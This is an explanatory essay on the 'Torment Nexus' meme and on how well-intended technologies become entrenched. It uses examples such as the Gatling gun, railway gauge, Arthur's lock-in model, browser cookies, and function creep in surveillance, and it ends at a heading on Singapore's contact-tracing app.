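# The "Torment Nexus" and how well-meant technology becomes entrenched harm

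## What the "Torment Nexus" is and the pattern it names

The "Torment Nexus" is an imaginary invention from a joke about the technology industry. Alex Blechman, a game designer and a writer for the satirical newspaper The Onion, posted the joke on Twitter on 8 November 2021. In it, a science-fiction author recalls inventing the Torment Nexus for a cautionary tale, and a tech company then announces that it has finally built it, "from classic sci-fi novel Don't Create The Torment Nexus". People now use the name for any harmful technology built despite a clear warning against it. They also use it, more loosely, for technology that was built with good intentions but did harm anyway, and that nobody could then get rid of. The looser sense is harder to explain, because the harm can happen without anyone being stupid or greedy.

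The joke's obvious target was Facebook, which less than two weeks earlier had renamed itself Meta and committed itself to building a "metaverse", a shared virtual world. Neal Stephenson coined that word in *Snow Crash* (1992), a satirical novel set in a dystopia. Within seven months the post had over 35,000 retweets and 120,800 likes, according to Know Your Meme's *Torment Nexus* entry, and people were posting it under product news. In February 2022 they applied it to MoviePass, a cinema subscription company that planned to use phone cameras to check that customers were watching its adverts, much as in an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In June they applied it to Netflix, which was turning *Squid Game*, its own drama about human exploitation, into a real game show. The harms in these examples are mild, and a reader can laugh at the comparison without believing that the story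 caused the product.

### Builders who misread the warning

In a November talk, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023), the British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross argued that science-fiction authors are terrible guides to the future, and that this matters because a number of billionaires listen to them. A month later, Stross made the argument to a wider public in an essay for Scientific American (2023), addressed to technology billionaires who want to build what they read about when they were young. Stross lists Elon Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's plans for giant orbital habitats and the $10 billion that Mark Zuckerberg had spent on the metaverse, and concludes that such men have "mistaken cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map".

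In New Scientist in December 2025, the journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz distinguished between two mistakes people make with stories. Newitz reserves "Torment Nexus" for fixing on the gadgets in a story and missing its point. Newitz's examples are the metaverse and Palantir, the data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded and named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. The other mistake, which Newitz calls the Blueprint Problem, is believing that a story offers an exact model of what comes next, so that copying it will bring a glorious future.

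In Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction*, the economist Noah Smith found no Torment Nexus on Stross's list, because Mars colonies, orbital habitats and long life mostly come from hopeful fiction. Smith also noted that Stross's essay makes two conflicting arguments. It blames billionaires for misreading warnings, but it also blames the genre for the right-wing and technophile assumptions it inherited from early magazine editors, which would mean the billionaires understood their reading very well. Smith grants that people do misread cautionary tales. After Michael Lewis published *Liar's Poker*, about the excesses of 1980s bond trading, many fans asked him how to get into the business.

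Smith seems right about the list. The metaverse comes closest to a real case, and even in *Snow Crash* the characters use the virtual world partly to get away from the dystopia. The reading habits of technology executives also support his view. Boucher and McAvan, in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), trace how often Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg recommend the novels of Iain M. Banks, which describe a utopia cared for by benevolent machines. They think the novels serve as "readymades", stock images with which executives justify what they already want to do, and doubt that such leaders are trying to turn fiction into fact.

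Better evidence of misreading comes from further down the industry. For *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation*, Mason-Wilkes interviewed 22 people in 2023 and 2024 who work on drones and air taxis in Britain, or on marketing them. One engineer, Scott, brought up *Stealth*, a film in which an artificially intelligent "wingman" aircraft goes rogue. Scott thought the film was awful but the concept was sound, since such a machine would reduce the risk to pilots. The company had designed a drone as an AI wingman for military aircraft, and a scale model of it stood in the next room. Another interviewee, Mo, took the warning in *Blade Runner* seriously and did not want to live in that future, but responded by designing drones that look less intrusive. Mason-Wilkes did not aim for a representative sample, and Scott's company may well have wanted a robot wingman for the same reasons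 that air forces do, regardless of the film. Still, the interviews show the habit of mind in the joke, in which people respond to a story by asking how they could build the technology and hardly ever whether anyone should.

### How far fiction is to blame

In a 2024 interview, the Sri Lankan novelist Vajra Chandrasekera professed to love the meme but complained that it "elides culpability" by letting authors say they were only warning people, when they also meant, a little, to make the thing sound cool. Stross partly agrees, saying in a passage of the talk quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) that writers like the Torment Nexus "because it's a cool setting for a noir detective story". Another novelist, China Miéville, disagrees in *China Miéville says we shouldn't blame science fiction for its bad readers*. Miéville argues that science fiction is always about the present in which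 its author writes, and blames rich people who are keener on settling Mars than on sorting out the world.

Both sides assume that fiction strongly influences what engineers build, but the evidence for that is thin. Hrdy and Brean, in *Testing the Gernsback Hypothesis* (2025), name the idea after Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, and look for traces of it in patents. They admit that patents are a poor place to look, because inventors leave out nearly all of the story of how they came to an idea. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), looked at research papers instead. They searched the full text of 5,812 papers from the leading conference on how people interact with computers, covering 1982 to 2017, for six spellings of "science fiction". They found 83 papers, but 31 mentioned it only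 trivially (a study participant who likes science-fiction books, for instance). That leaves 52, or under one per cent, and only 21 of those name a particular work or author. The search would miss a paper that mentions a film by title alone, and researchers don't have to cite fiction that influenced them. The count therefore doesn't rule out influence, though it shows few traces of it where one would most expect them.

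A product's resemblance to an earlier story is weak evidence that the story inspired it. Writers extrapolate from the research of their day and engineers continue that research, so both can arrive at the same device independently. The University of Warwick's *prescience prediction extrapolation* explains science fiction's successful predictions this way. Researchers can also influence fiction, as when Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

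The favourite example of fiction becoming fact is the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells described in *The World Set Free* before the First World War. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and filed for patents on it in 1934. Pacific Standard's *Can Science Fiction Spur Science Innovation?* points out that Szilard denied Wells had prompted the question of whether atomic energy was possible, and the discovery of the neutron in 1932 was a more direct influence. But Wells did make Szilard fear the consequences. Szilard wanted to keep the patent from the public because he knew what a chain reaction would mean, and he explained, "I knew because I had read H.G. Wells" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2020, from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb). He understood the warning and tried to act on it, but the United States dropped two atomic bombs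 on Japan eleven years after the patent filing.

### Builders who mean well

If people can take a warning seriously and still end up with the thing it warned against, misreading the warning is not the main problem. Some people who repeat the joke have moved toward this view. In July 2023 Jim Ray published a satire in the voice of a Torment Nexus employee who looks back on the job after the company has released an arch-demon. Readers shared it under the heading *I found it interesting and rewarding* (2023). It satirizes the ordinary worker, who never read the novel and liked the project. This criticism is easy to overdo. In a forum thread on *how to not build the torment nexus*, one commenter objected that most technology workers install email servers for medium-sized firms or write databases for hospitals, and are not building a Torment Nexus.

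The wider pattern has four steps. Someone sets out to do something good, or at least harmless. They produce a tool that works. Then a new user or the tool's owners put it to a new use that does harm. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the tool, including budgets, jobs, habits and rivals' plans, that people are unwilling to accept the disruption of withdrawing it.

Richard Gatling, who invented the hand-cranked machine gun that bears his name, clearly described the first step in a letter. He had designed a rice-sowing machine, a wheat drill and a steam plough before the American Civil War. On 15 June 1877 he wrote to Elizabeth Jarvis, a niece of the widow of Samuel Colt, whose factory made the guns (*the gatling gun*, 2018). He told her that in Indianapolis in 1861 he had watched troops leave for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come back, and that most of the dead had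 died of sickness and exposure. He reasoned that a gun that let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for big armies, so fewer men would face battle or disease. His argument was about manpower, although American Heritage counts him among the many weapon makers who hoped to frighten people out of fighting.

The gun more or less worked. Gatling received a patent on 4 November 1862, and the first model had six barrels and fired 350 rounds a minute, though it sometimes jammed. One group of new users appeared within weeks of the letter to Jarvis. American railway workers struck across the country that summer, and on 24 August 1877 the Gatling Gun Company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad to suggest that the railroad arm itself before the next riot. In the letter, which Harry's Place transcribes in *One Gatling with a full supply of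 ammunition, can clear a street* (2013), the company promised that a single gun with enough ammunition could clear a street or track "and keep it clear".

Armies did not shrink either. Gatling had assumed that a general whose soldiers could each do the work of a hundred would want fewer soldiers. But the general could keep them all and have a hundred times the firepower, and would have to if the enemy did the same. The states that fought the First World War had far better machine guns than Gatling's and fielded larger armies than any before them. The fourth step applies to machine guns in general, since the US Army retired Gatling's own model in 1911. No army could safely give up machine guns while its rivals kept theirs.

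Gatling's letter may not be a reliable account of his motives, because he wrote it fifteen years after the patent, when he had guns to sell. House Divided's *Richard Jordan Gatling (American National Biography)* gives another origin for the gun, a suggestion from a Colonel R. A. Maxwell that the Union army would need such a weapon. Similar doubts apply to many builders' accounts of their own motives.

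### What falls outside the pattern

The pattern differs from malice, accident and isolated misuse. A person who writes software to extort money from hospitals intends the harm from the start, and the remedy is to catch that person. In an accident, such as a bridge collapse, the tool fails and engineers can look for the fault, whereas Gatling's gun did harm by working. If a police clerk looks up a former partner in a database, the department can dismiss the clerk and keep the database as it was. The third step has happened if the department itself starts to run such searches every day for a purpose that nobody mentioned when it bought the system. The fourth has also happened if its officers can no longer do their jobs without those searches.

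The third step is easiest where a technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful, usually military, purposes. Drones are an example. Victor, an executive at one of the civilian start-ups that Mason-Wilkes visited, dreaded any association with the "death drones" of the war in Ukraine and had given the company's prototype the rounded look of *The Jetsons*, a cheerful cartoon about the future. The styling may reassure the neighbours, but it doesn't change what the drone can carry. Most useful technologies have some dual use, so the property alone predicts little.

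A system is entrenched when it stays in use because the consequences of removing it have become too serious, whatever people now think of it. Removing it might be expensive, stop work that depends on it, or give a rival an advantage. Entrenchment can be harmless, as with a city's sewers, which few people mind. It becomes a problem when people have changed their minds about a system and it stays in use anyway.

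Scholars have described several ways in which a working tool becomes one that people cannot give up, and four matter most. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, so an early and perhaps arbitrary choice can make every alternative harder to adopt later. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or its data to purposes other than the one that justified it. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people each contributed a little. Organisational momentum keeps a project going after its original reasons have gone, because people's careers, budgets and reputations have come to depend on it.

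## How path dependence makes early choices costly to reverse

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, although the economic historian Douglas Puffert notes that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. The width comes from George Stephenson, the British engineer who built early modern railways and already knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle that had used horse-drawn carts. Later railways copied it so that their trains could run onto existing lines, and it has outlasted all of the original track and rolling stock.

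Railway gauge is a case of path dependence. Stephenson could have picked another width at almost no cost. A railway company changing its gauge now would have to replace its track and trains, and would lose through traffic with neighbouring railways. The choice was easy at the start because little depended on it, and it got little thought for the same reason.

### Arthur's two technologies

Economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers start with no preference, but each side becomes a better choice as more people use it. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, everyone else will choose it too. Once they have, a modest payment would not persuade any single driver to switch.

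In Arthur's model, many people arrive one at a time, and each chooses one of two technologies, A or B, and keeps it. Half are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B, and they come in random order. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each is worth more to a newcomer the more people have already chosen it. This might be because users can swap parts or files, or because makers learn from experience.

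*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the numerical example that economists usually quote. Two types of adopter, R and S, choose between technologies A and B. An R-type gets 10 units of value from A or 8 from B, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the technology chosen. An S-type gets 8 from A or 10 from B, plus the same 0.1 per earlier adopter. The first adopters choose the technology they prefer. But if 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B, the next S-type would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B, and so chooses A despite preferring B.

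If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, an S-type chooses A when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which reduces to *a* − *b* > 20. Only the lead matters, not the total number of users. R-types already prefer A, so once A's lead passes 20 everybody chooses A, which widens the lead further. This is lock-in, the point in a path-dependent process after which every new adopter chooses the option already ahead. B locks in the same way if its lead passes 20.

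| A's lead over B | What an R-type gains by choosing A over B | What an S-type gains by choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 3 | −1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 12 | 8 |

Before lock-in, the lead is a random walk. It rises by one when an R-type arrives and falls by one when an S-type does, and the market locks in when the lead reaches 21 in either direction. Let T(*d*) be the average number of further adopters needed for lock-in when the lead is *d*. The next adopter moves the lead to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability, so T(*d*) = 1 + ½T(*d* + 1) + ½T(*d* − 1), with T(21) = T(−21) = 0. The solution is T(*d*) = 441 − *d*², so a market that starts level locks in after 441 adopters on average. Lock-in times vary widely, with about half of all markets locking in within roughly 335 adopters and one in ten still open after 900.

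These figures hold if an S-type who is indifferent, at a lead of 20, sticks with B. If indifferent adopters choose at random instead, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the average falls to about 414, but this doesn't change the argument.

In the same walk, when A leads by *d*, its chance of winning the whole market is (21 + *d*)/42. An R-type arriving first raises that chance from 50 to 52 per cent, and an S-type lowers it to 48. Who comes first therefore shifts A's chance by nearly five percentage points, while someone who arrives after lock-in has no influence on the winner. Arthur called accidents such as the order of arrival "historical small events". An observer who knew everybody's tastes and payoffs could be sure that one technology would take over, but not which one.

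Suppose a government decides, when A is 100 ahead, that it would prefer B. It would have to pay the next S-type 8 units to choose B, or the next R-type 12. At the start, an R-type would have wanted only 2, and S-types would have chosen B for nothing. Paying one person achieves little, because the next will choose A again. To bring the lead down to 20, the government must pay 80 people in a row. The average payment is a tenth of the lead, which falls from 100 to 21 as they choose, so the expected total is 484 units. Even then, B could win without further payments, but A would still win 41 times in 42.

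Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies are useless after lock-in and that a government that clearly favours one technology should intervene on its behalf at the outset. But he admitted that a government may have no way to know which technology deserves the help, because the eventual value of an undeveloped option is hard to estimate and trying many of them is expensive.

Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use up the good dam sites. When returns diminish in this way, people turn away from whichever option gets too far ahead, so its lead stays limited and the market settles near an even split whatever happened early on. Two technologies can also share a market if their returns rise for a while and then level off. Arthur said in 1983 that nobody had yet shown how much of the real economy fits the model.

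### Keyboards and foresight

The economic historian Paul David, the other founder of the idea, studied it through real cases. He listed three conditions for path dependence, and railway gauge meets all of them. The first is technical interrelatedness. Wheels and track have to fit each other, so a railway that replaces only the worn-out part must keep the old width. The second is increasing returns to the use of a common technique, which railways get from running trains over each other's lines. The third is what David called the "quasi-irreversibility of investment". Money spent on rails can't be recovered, and neither can the years people spent learning a skill.

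David's best-known case, from 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming. That machine soon went out of use. In David's account, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists were available, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The Dvorak keyboard, a rival from the 1930s, never came into wide use.

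The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in 1990. Arthur had repeated a report that typists were 35 per cent faster on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at two to six per cent at most, too little to justify the cost of retraining. Their account of how QWERTY won is less convincing, because they argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards but, as Puffert, who sides with David, points out, gave no evidence that manufacturers did so. QWERTY may well be path-dependent, but it is a weak example of a costly mistake.

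Their broader criticism, in 1995, concerned another of Arthur's tables, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which raises A's value and leaves B's unchanged, so everyone after that chooses A too. A hundred adopters of A get 1,495 units in total, but they would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

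Liebowitz and Margolis replied that somebody would notice the missing 390. An owner of B could pay the first customer 6 units to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on down to nothing for the twenty-first. These payments would total 63 units, which the owner could recover later by raising the price. They concluded that markets rarely leave a mistake in place if fixing it would be worth the cost. They did not count an outcome as a mistake if fixing it would cost more than it gained, since nothing better was really available.

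The defenders of path dependence answered that this assumes a lot of foresight. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had already written that Arthur's approach applies where people's expectations rest on limited information. The owner of B won't spend the 63 units if they also think A will stay ahead. David had made a similar point in 1987, that lock-in can happen before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. Puffert adds that the two camps are partly arguing about different things. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether markets fail, while David and Arthur mostly ask whether history decides which outcome a market reaches.

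Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that few people have shown a market stuck with something clearly worse that it could profitably have replaced. But their argument depends on an owner who would gain from the replacement, and Arthur assumed that nobody owned either of the competing technologies. Their argument also does little to address worries about entrenchment, because a system that everyone regrets still passes their test if removal would cost more than it is worth.

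### Efficient and harmful at once

"Inefficient" has a narrow meaning in these models because only the adopters' payoffs count. Arthur called a process efficient if, at every stage, the options people had taken were worth at least as much to adopters as those they had passed over. Suppose every use of A harms a bystander by 3 units, through pollution or surveillance. Because the bystander isn't an adopter, the payoffs in the model don't change, so A locks in as often as before and is just as efficient by Arthur's definition. Conversely, QWERTY may be inefficient but hardly hurts anyone.

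The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed has the same gap. Their entrepreneur can afford to break a bad lock-in because the people who benefit are customers, who can pay. Nobody earns anything by sparing bystanders, so a harmful system can persist among people who have perfect foresight and are well served by it, until someone changes their payoffs from outside, for example by taxing the harm.

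A tool's lead can become self-sustaining even if the tool doesn't improve, because adopters respond to the gap between having it and not having it. Machine guns spread among rival armies this way. Each purchase made it more dangerous for the neighbours to go without, which widened the gap just as a rising payoff from the guns themselves would have.

### Momentum in large systems

Arthur's adopters only want to use a technology, but a large technical system also includes people who earn their living from it. As people, money and institutions gather around such a system, it becomes more resistant to change, which the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his description of a mass of machines and structures, together with businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools,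 all moving in a direction and at a perceptible speed.

A new technological system is shaped by its surroundings. Hughes (1991) reports in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and ten different frequencies of current, while Chicago had a single consolidated supply. The difference arose because Parliament had written its electricity laws to protect local governments, not because British engineers were worse than American ones. Some of these governments had boundaries that went back to medieval parishes, and they didn't want power lines that extended beyond their control. Hughes thought that as a system matures, it comes to influence its surroundings more than they influence it, as it trains its own engineers and shapes the rules that apply to it.

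Hughes first worked the idea out in a 1969 article on German synthetic petrol. During the First World War, chemists at the German company BASF had mastered the high-pressure process that makes ammonia. Afterwards they looked for another use for their skill and plant, and settled on making petrol from coal. By 1931 their factory at Leuna, by then part of the combine IG Farben, was producing 100,000 tons a year, but the Depression had ruined the market. In December 1933 the company signed a contract to supply the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel for rearmament. Hughes argued that, whatever its managers believed, a company with an expensive technology and no customers had strong reasons to sign. He did not set out to refute the charge that Farben's officials had conspired with the Nazis.

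Momentum can also lead to better uses of a technology. In 1916 the US Congress authorised plants to make nitrates for explosives, and dams to power them. Work on the Wilson Dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, started in 1918, but the war ended before the dam was ready. Its first generator began running in 1925. Time magazine put the cost of the project at $160 million and described a decade of debate over whether the government should run it for farmers or sell or lease it. Meanwhile the site stood almost idle, though the government sold some electricity from it to a private utility.

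The act that ended the argument, reprinted in *Why United States?*, created the Tennessee Valley Authority on 18 May 1933. The act's first stated purpose was to maintain and operate "the properties now owned by the United States" near Muscle Shoals, followed by flood control and navigation. In a 1994 essay Hughes compared the dam to a magnetic field that drew in plans suited to it. The dam outlived its original purpose, and people then looked for a new one. The case doesn't prove that Muscle Shoals caused the Authority, because Franklin Roosevelt's government might have built dams in the valley anyway. A decade later the Authority's cheap electricity helped bring the atomic bomb project's uranium plants to Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

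Hughes insisted that systems with momentum never become autonomous, and that a war, a depression or a determined regulator can deflect them. His concept is much looser than Arthur's. Nobody can measure a system's momentum in advance, and researchers can easily infer it from the same resistance it is meant to explain. The concept is more useful as a guide to what to look for, such as specialised staff, plant with only one use, or a programme of record, which is a US military programme with its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI project for analysing drone video, later became a programme of record. Momentum also differs from escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because of what they have already put in, since a system with momentum may be working very well.

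The car shows how the two ideas fit together. *Momentum*, an essay on the website of the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, describes how Americans who took up private cars also built remote suburbs and dismantled their public transport. They could no longer go back to the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served. Earlier drivers, road builders and car makers have already set the payoffs for anyone who now chooses between a car and a bus.

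### Control before knowledge, knowledge before control

Arthur's advice to act early assumes that someone already knows which harms to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an Edwardian royal commission on the motor car, which considered the most serious problem to be the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

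In Arthur's example, a regulator could have changed an R-type's choice at the start with a subsidy of 2 units, but had no reason to. Once A is 100 adopters ahead, the regulator has a reason, but the subsidy needed is 12 units. Better forecasting would help, but Collingridge doubted that it could ever be good enough. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply, and keeping alternatives alive even if performance suffers somewhat. Following this advice means giving up some of the benefits of scale and standardisation that increasing returns provide.

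The dilemma can also serve as an excuse. It applies when nobody could have foreseen the harm, and people can easily claim afterwards that this was so. It does not apply to a Torment Nexus in the strict sense, because the builders were clearly warned. It mostly does not apply to the browser cookie either, because the cookie's designers recognised the harm within about two years.

### The browser cookie

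In 1994, the web had no built-in way to link one request to the next from the same person, so an online shop could not keep track of a customer's basket. Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, took on the problem that summer. One obvious solution was to give every browser a permanent number and show it to every site. Montulli rejected this because sites could then have compared numbers and followed people around the web. In his design, a site stores a small piece of text on the visitor's computer, and the browser returns it only to that site. This let sites recognise their own visitors without learning about other sites' visitors. He called the piece of text a cookie, from "magic cookie", a programmers' term for a token that one program hands to another.

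The way browsers assemble pages left a gap in this protection. A newspaper's page can include an image stored on another company's server, which the browser fetches with a separate request. The browser treats that company as a site in its own right, so the company can set a cookie and get it back. If an advertising network supplies banners to a newspaper, a pharmacy and a travel agent, it receives the same cookie from a reader on all three sites, usually with the address of the page the reader is viewing. The browser is still following Montulli's rule, but the network has the cross-site record that the rule was meant to prevent. Advertising networks such as DoubleClick were doing this by 1996.

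People objected almost at once. The Financial Times reported on cookies in February 1996, and the engineers already writing a formal standard for them began to consider third-party cookies. Montulli and David Kristol, of Bell Labs, published that standard in February 1997 as RFC 2109, one of the documents that define how the internet works. It advised browsers to refuse third-party cookies unless users chose to allow them. Advertising companies protested. Netscape and Microsoft, which made nearly all the browsers in use, left third-party cookies switched on. A revised standard in 2000 repeated the advice, again without success, and the next one, in 2011, let browser makers decide.

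The web was small in 1997, and a different default would have been easy to adopt. Changing it became harder because the payoffs rose with adoption, much as they do in Arthur's model. Each additional site that carried a network's banners made the network's profiles more complete, which attracted advertisers, whose money attracted more sites. Firms that measured audiences or ran logins across several sites also built their products on the same cookies, an example of David's interrelatedness. All these adopters benefited. The readers in the profiles were like the bystander who isn't in the queue, although they did get free pages in return.

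Estimates of how much publishers would lose without third-party cookies differ widely. Google reported in 2019 that disabling them for a random share of visitors cut 500 large publishers' revenue from those visitors by an average of 52 per cent. That year the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of advert sales at a large American media company and found that a visitor's cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about four per cent. Google has an interest in the larger figure, and its experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a general ban, because advertisers could move their money to visitors who still had cookies.

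Mozilla and Apple did restrict third-party cookies. Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies from March 2020. Neither company sells much advertising on other people's websites. Google does, and it also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. In January 2020 it announced that Chrome would drop third-party cookies within two years, once it had built replacements that let advertisers reach people without tracking individuals.

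The obstacles came largely from the firms that depended on the cookies. Google knows a great deal about people from its own search engine and from YouTube, so rival advertising companies complained that a ban would hurt them far more than it would hurt Google. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in January 2021, and Google promised not to remove the cookies until the regulator was satisfied. Google moved the deadline to 2023, then 2024, then 2025. In January 2024 it switched off third-party cookies for one per cent of Chrome's users, about 30 million people, as a test. That July it gave up the plan and proposed to ask users to choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped the separate prompt, which left Chrome with the default that Kristol and Montulli had advised against 28 years earlier. In October it retired most of the replacement tools.

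## How surveillance tools acquire new uses

Surveillance systems often grow through function creep, in which someone uses existing records for a new purpose. Third-party cookies, by contrast, spread because more and more companies wanted to use them for the same purpose. Function creep needs no new equipment, and the people in the records usually can't tell that it has happened.

Suppose a town buys cameras that read number plates, so that the police can find stolen cars. The cameras photograph every car, because a computer has to check each plate against the police list to find the stolen ones. The town could delete the non-matching plates within seconds, but it keeps them for a month because some owners report a theft days later and the police then want to search earlier records. The town now has a record of where people drove. Because each plate is registered to an owner, officials can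 link that record to names, addresses and any other information they hold.

Eventually the tax office hears about the plate-camera records and wants to use them to check whether people who claim to live elsewhere really do. No law specifically addresses this use, but an older one lets officials demand any records relevant to an inquiry, including these. The town can comply by email, and refusing would take new legislation. At first an officer asks about one person at a time. Then the requests become so frequent that the town gives the tax office its own login, and officers start to plan their inquiries around the records.

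The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but nobody had written a paper about the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that transforms the system imperceptibly and is open to dispute for that reason. In the town, the cameras take the same pictures and the database answers the same kind of query, so anyone watching the equipment would see only more searches, even though the system's purpose has changed. Koops thinks the term is useful in arguments because people can use it to point out a change in kind that looks like more of the same, and to call for the debate that was skipped. If a council openly debated and approved the tax office's request, the system's purpose would change, but this would hardly count as function creep under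 his definition.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that writers regularly treat function creep as an exception. It argues that surveillance systems normally gain new functions, since the ability to add them is one of their main features. This seems right about databases, which people buy because they can run new queries on them. That doesn't mean every possible use will happen, and the costs explain a good deal about which ones do.

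### What a search costs once the cameras are up

Suppose the town's network costs $1 million to build and $1 per search, and the town expects it to save $1.5 million worth of stolen cars, so building it makes sense. Finding false tax addresses is worth $50,000 and takes 2,000 searches. Building the network for that purpose alone would lose the town $952,000. Once the network exists, the searches cost $2,000 and leave a gain of $48,000.

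Unlike people caught in escalation of commitment, the tax office correctly ignores the $1 million the town has already spent, because nothing its officers do can recover it. A single use had to be worth more than $1 million to justify building the network by itself, but once the network exists, any new use only has to be worth more than a dollar a search. Thirty uses the size of the tax office's would be worth $1.5 million, as much as the stolen cars, and the council that approved the cameras would have considered none of them.

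The tax office's calculation also leaves out the people whose movements its officers look up. If those people would together pay $70,000 to avoid the searches, the searches do $22,000 more harm than good, even though the tax office gains a net $48,000. Like the bystander in Arthur's model, these people bear losses that never affect anyone's choice.

New uses can also entrench a camera network. Suppose a town spends $100,000 a year on cameras to catch car thieves, and the thieves move to another town. The original purpose no longer justifies the expense. But if three town offices each gain $48,000 a year from the records, the cameras are still worth running, and all three offices will object to taking them down.

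The price of a search matters more than the price of the network. At $25 a search the tax office would gain nothing, because 2,000 searches would use up the whole $50,000. Requiring officers to write out a reason and wait for a supervisor to check it could easily cost $25 a search in staff time. Deleting the plate records sooner would also reduce the gain, by making each search less useful.

### When one step makes the next likelier

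A new use that costs little is tempting, but in a democracy other people may still vote against it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh tried to work out when they will. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. The two decisions may be easy to tell apart in principle, but Volokh asks whether other voters, judges and legislators will stop where you would.

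Volokh's main example for surveillance is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In the cautious version, the police wipe the tapes every day and use no face recognition. In the stronger version, they keep the tapes and recognise faces. Volokh imagines that 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want only the cautious version and 60 per cent would like the stronger one. He also assumes that 30 per cent of each of the two groups that want cameras will vote no as long as the town has to pay for them. A proposal needs about 55 per cent to pass.

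| Voters | Share (%) | Yes to the stronger version at the start | Yes to the cautious version at the start | Yes to the stronger version once cameras exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Want only the cautious version | 20 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Want the stronger version | 60 | 42 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 56 | 60 |

The stronger version would fail if proposed at the start. The cautious version passes, and once the town has paid for the cameras, the 18 per cent who liked the stronger version but objected to its cost no longer have a reason to oppose it. The stronger version then passes, though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The 14 per cent who supported the cautious version end up with the outcome they least wanted, which they could have prevented by voting no. They can't reverse it later, because only 40 per cent of voters would now choose no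 cameras over the stronger version.

Volokh's slope depends on that 18 per cent. If instead 30 per cent want no cameras, 40 per cent want the cautious version, 30 per cent want the stronger one, and cost doesn't affect anybody's vote, the middle group can vote with those who want the stronger version to install the cameras, then with those who want none to block the stronger version. A constitutional right may also block the next step, or a town may keep that step expensive by deliberately buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. A first step can also make the next one less likely if it fails badly or rouses opponents.

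A surveillance tool that only partly works can create pressure for stricter rules. In 2001 Volokh wrote an article supporting red-light cameras that photograph the driver, under a rule that let car owners escape the fine if someone else had been driving. Readers pointed out that drivers could wear floppy hats and large sunglasses, which would tempt the authorities to fine the owner no matter who was driving. Volokh admitted he hadn't considered this, although he didn't think the outcome was bad.

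The percentages in the street-lamp example are invented. Volokh wanted to use real case studies but decided that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. He does pass on a real example from another law professor, Peter Swire. When the US government introduced Social Security numbers, it assured people that they would not become national identity numbers. After paying to set up the system, it was tempted to use the numbers for many other things.

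People vote at each step in the street-lamp example, but nobody voted on the tax office's request, which fits another of Volokh's mechanisms better. American police can get a warrant to search a house if they have good reason to think an illegal gun is inside. If the government registered all guns and later banned them, the register would probably give police that reason for every owner listed, letting them use a power they already had.

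### Singapore's contact-tracing app

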